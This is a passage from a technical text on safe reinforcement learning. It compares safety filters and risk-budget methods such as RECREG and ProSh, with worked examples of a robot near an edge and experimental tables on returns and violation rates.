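Goodall and Belardinelli describe a looser rule that keeps a running budget. After each step it subtracts only the immediate risk $r$ of a violation and conditions on survival, so a budget $b$ becomes $(b-r)/(1-r)$. This rule is too loose for the robot. A fast step from steady has no immediate risk, so the budget stays at 0.2 until the robot reaches the edge. One slow step there reduces it to 0.111, which still permits fast steps once the robot is steady again. The average allowance is correct at every step, but if the robot slips a second time, it reaches the edge with a budget of 0.111, while the least achievable failure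 probability there is nearly 0.2. Overall, the robot fails with probability of about 0.27.

### RECREG and risk budgets compared

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best policy under their budget conditions is also best among all policies that meet the failure limit. RECREG has no such guarantee. With learned values, its task policy converges to the best policy under the stepwise levels, which may earn less reward.

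The experiments favour RECREG all the same. Goodall and Belardinelli compared the two methods with exact transition probabilities:

| Task | Required survival | RECREG: return / survival | Risk budgets: return / survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 / 0.951 | −26.0 / 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.00 / 1.000 | 0.93 / 0.978 |
| Grid world with bombs | 0.99 | 26.3 / 0.997 | 19.0 / 0.985 |
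| Small Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995 / 0.997 | 0.966 / 0.993 |

RECREG had higher returns on every task. Each method fell slightly short of the required survival once, by about the sampling error. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the lower returns of the agent with risk budgets to harder learning, since it has to pick an allowance for every possible next state as well as an action.

In the original experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the budget method did better than the other methods tested. It met limits between 0.001 and 0.05 throughout training, including on a version of Pacman with more than 100,000 states. Two standard algorithms for constrained problems seemed to learn the constraint but failed to optimise the reward in any task. The budget method learned the safe route in the bridge tasks much more slowly than an unconstrained agent learned the dangerous one.

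### Errors in the estimated risk

A real filter uses estimated failure probabilities. If an estimate may be wrong by up to $e$, the filter should accept an action only if the estimate is at most $\epsilon_t - e$. If $\epsilon_t$ is 0.002 and $e$ is 0.003, this threshold is negative, so the filter cannot accept any action.

The version of RECREG with a learned model uses this margin. By the earlier bound on model errors, an error of at most $e/H$ in the transition probabilities is small enough. The theorem guarantees this accuracy if the number of visits to each state-action pair grows like $(H/e)^2$ times the number of states. The media-streaming task has 20 states, a horizon of 5 and, with equal levels, a risk level of 0.001. For $e = 0.0005$, the formula gives about two billion visits per state-action pair, before a further logarithmic factor.

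In practice the agents trained on far less, which affected results in small Pacman, an environment with 8,124 states. With exact probabilities, RECREG survived in 99.7% of episodes. With the learned critic it survived in 89.4%, below the required 99%. With a learned transition model it survived in 98.4%, but its return fell from 0.995 to 0.063, so it almost never collected the food.

A filter that underestimates the least achievable failure probability can let the agent enter a state where even the safest policy would exceed the remaining risk budget. Overestimating it restricts the agent more than necessary but keeps it within the limit, provided that every state has an action for which the expected estimate at the next state is no higher than the current estimate. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore compute an upper bound, because ordinary value iteration gives only a lower bound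 when stopped early.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents uncertainty as a set of possible transition probabilities, and its filter requires safety under the worst of them. When the set is estimated from samples, the guarantee holds with high confidence. In the experiments, the return recovered as the number of samples grew.

RECREG's version for video games and robots has a weaker theoretical basis. Before each action, it simulates 512 possible futures with a learned model and applies a fixed level of 0.01. In Seaquest it looks 30 or 50 steps ahead, but episodes last up to 27,000 steps. Over an episode, the levels add up to far more than 1, so the theorem would guarantee nothing even with a perfect model.

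### When no action qualifies

With exact values and properly divided budgets, the safest action always qualifies. If no action qualifies, then either the estimates are wrong, something happened that the model does not include, or the thresholds were set without accounting for unavoidable risk. Most filters then take the safest action, as Heck and colleagues and RECREG do. This is sensible, but it does not restore the guarantee. If the budget is 0.1 in a state where even the best policy fails with probability 0.2, the designer can no longer guarantee a failure probability of at most 0.1 from that state.

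In a milder case, the proposed action is too risky but the safest one leaves some budget over. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) randomises between the two. If the proposed action needs a budget of $u$, the safest needs $w$ and the agent has $q$, the agent takes the safest action with probability $(u-q)/(u-w)$. A steady robot with 100 steps left and a budget of 0.108 needs 0.112 to move fast and 0.103 to move slow, so it moves slow with probability about 0.45. ProSh budgets the expected discounted cost rather than the failure probability, and its bound on that cost depends on the accuracy of a learned critic.

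A recovery policy can prevent some of these situations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) accepts an action only if a backup policy could, with high probability, return the system within $N$ steps to a set of states that it never has to leave. The robot on the platform has no such set unless it can stop or wait. Giving such a robot a safe way to stop may help more than improving the filter.

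### The cost in reward

To keep its failure probability within the limit of 0.2, the robot takes about 10 fast steps instead of 57. No filter can avoid much of this loss of speed, because each fast step carries a risk of failure. The avoidable loss comes from unused risk budget. With RECREG's equal levels, for example, the robot fails with probability 0.103, although the designer would have accepted 0.2.

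Goodall and Belardinelli measured the cost on three simulated robot tasks, with and without their filter:

| Task | Return without filter | Return with filter | Violation rate without filter | Violation rate with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier course | 22.2 | 17.3 | 0.056 | 0.005 |
| Point robot, harder course | 20.6 | 7.9 | 0.188 | 0.021 |
| Car | 17.4 | 7.6 | 0.084 | 0.004 |

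Violations fell by about 90% or more, while the robots' return fell by between 20% and 60%. In Seaquest, where following the safety rules is similar to playing well, the filter raised the average score from 2,440 to 3,140.

The drawbacks of filtering depend partly on how the agent learns while the filter is active. If the agent credits its own proposal with the result of a replacement action, it may keep proposing dangerous actions that the filter has to block. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore advises training the critic on the action the machine actually took. RECREG also gives all rejected actions a value of zero, so the task policy learns to stop proposing them. This works only if rewards are never negative, since otherwise a rejected action could look better than every permitted one.
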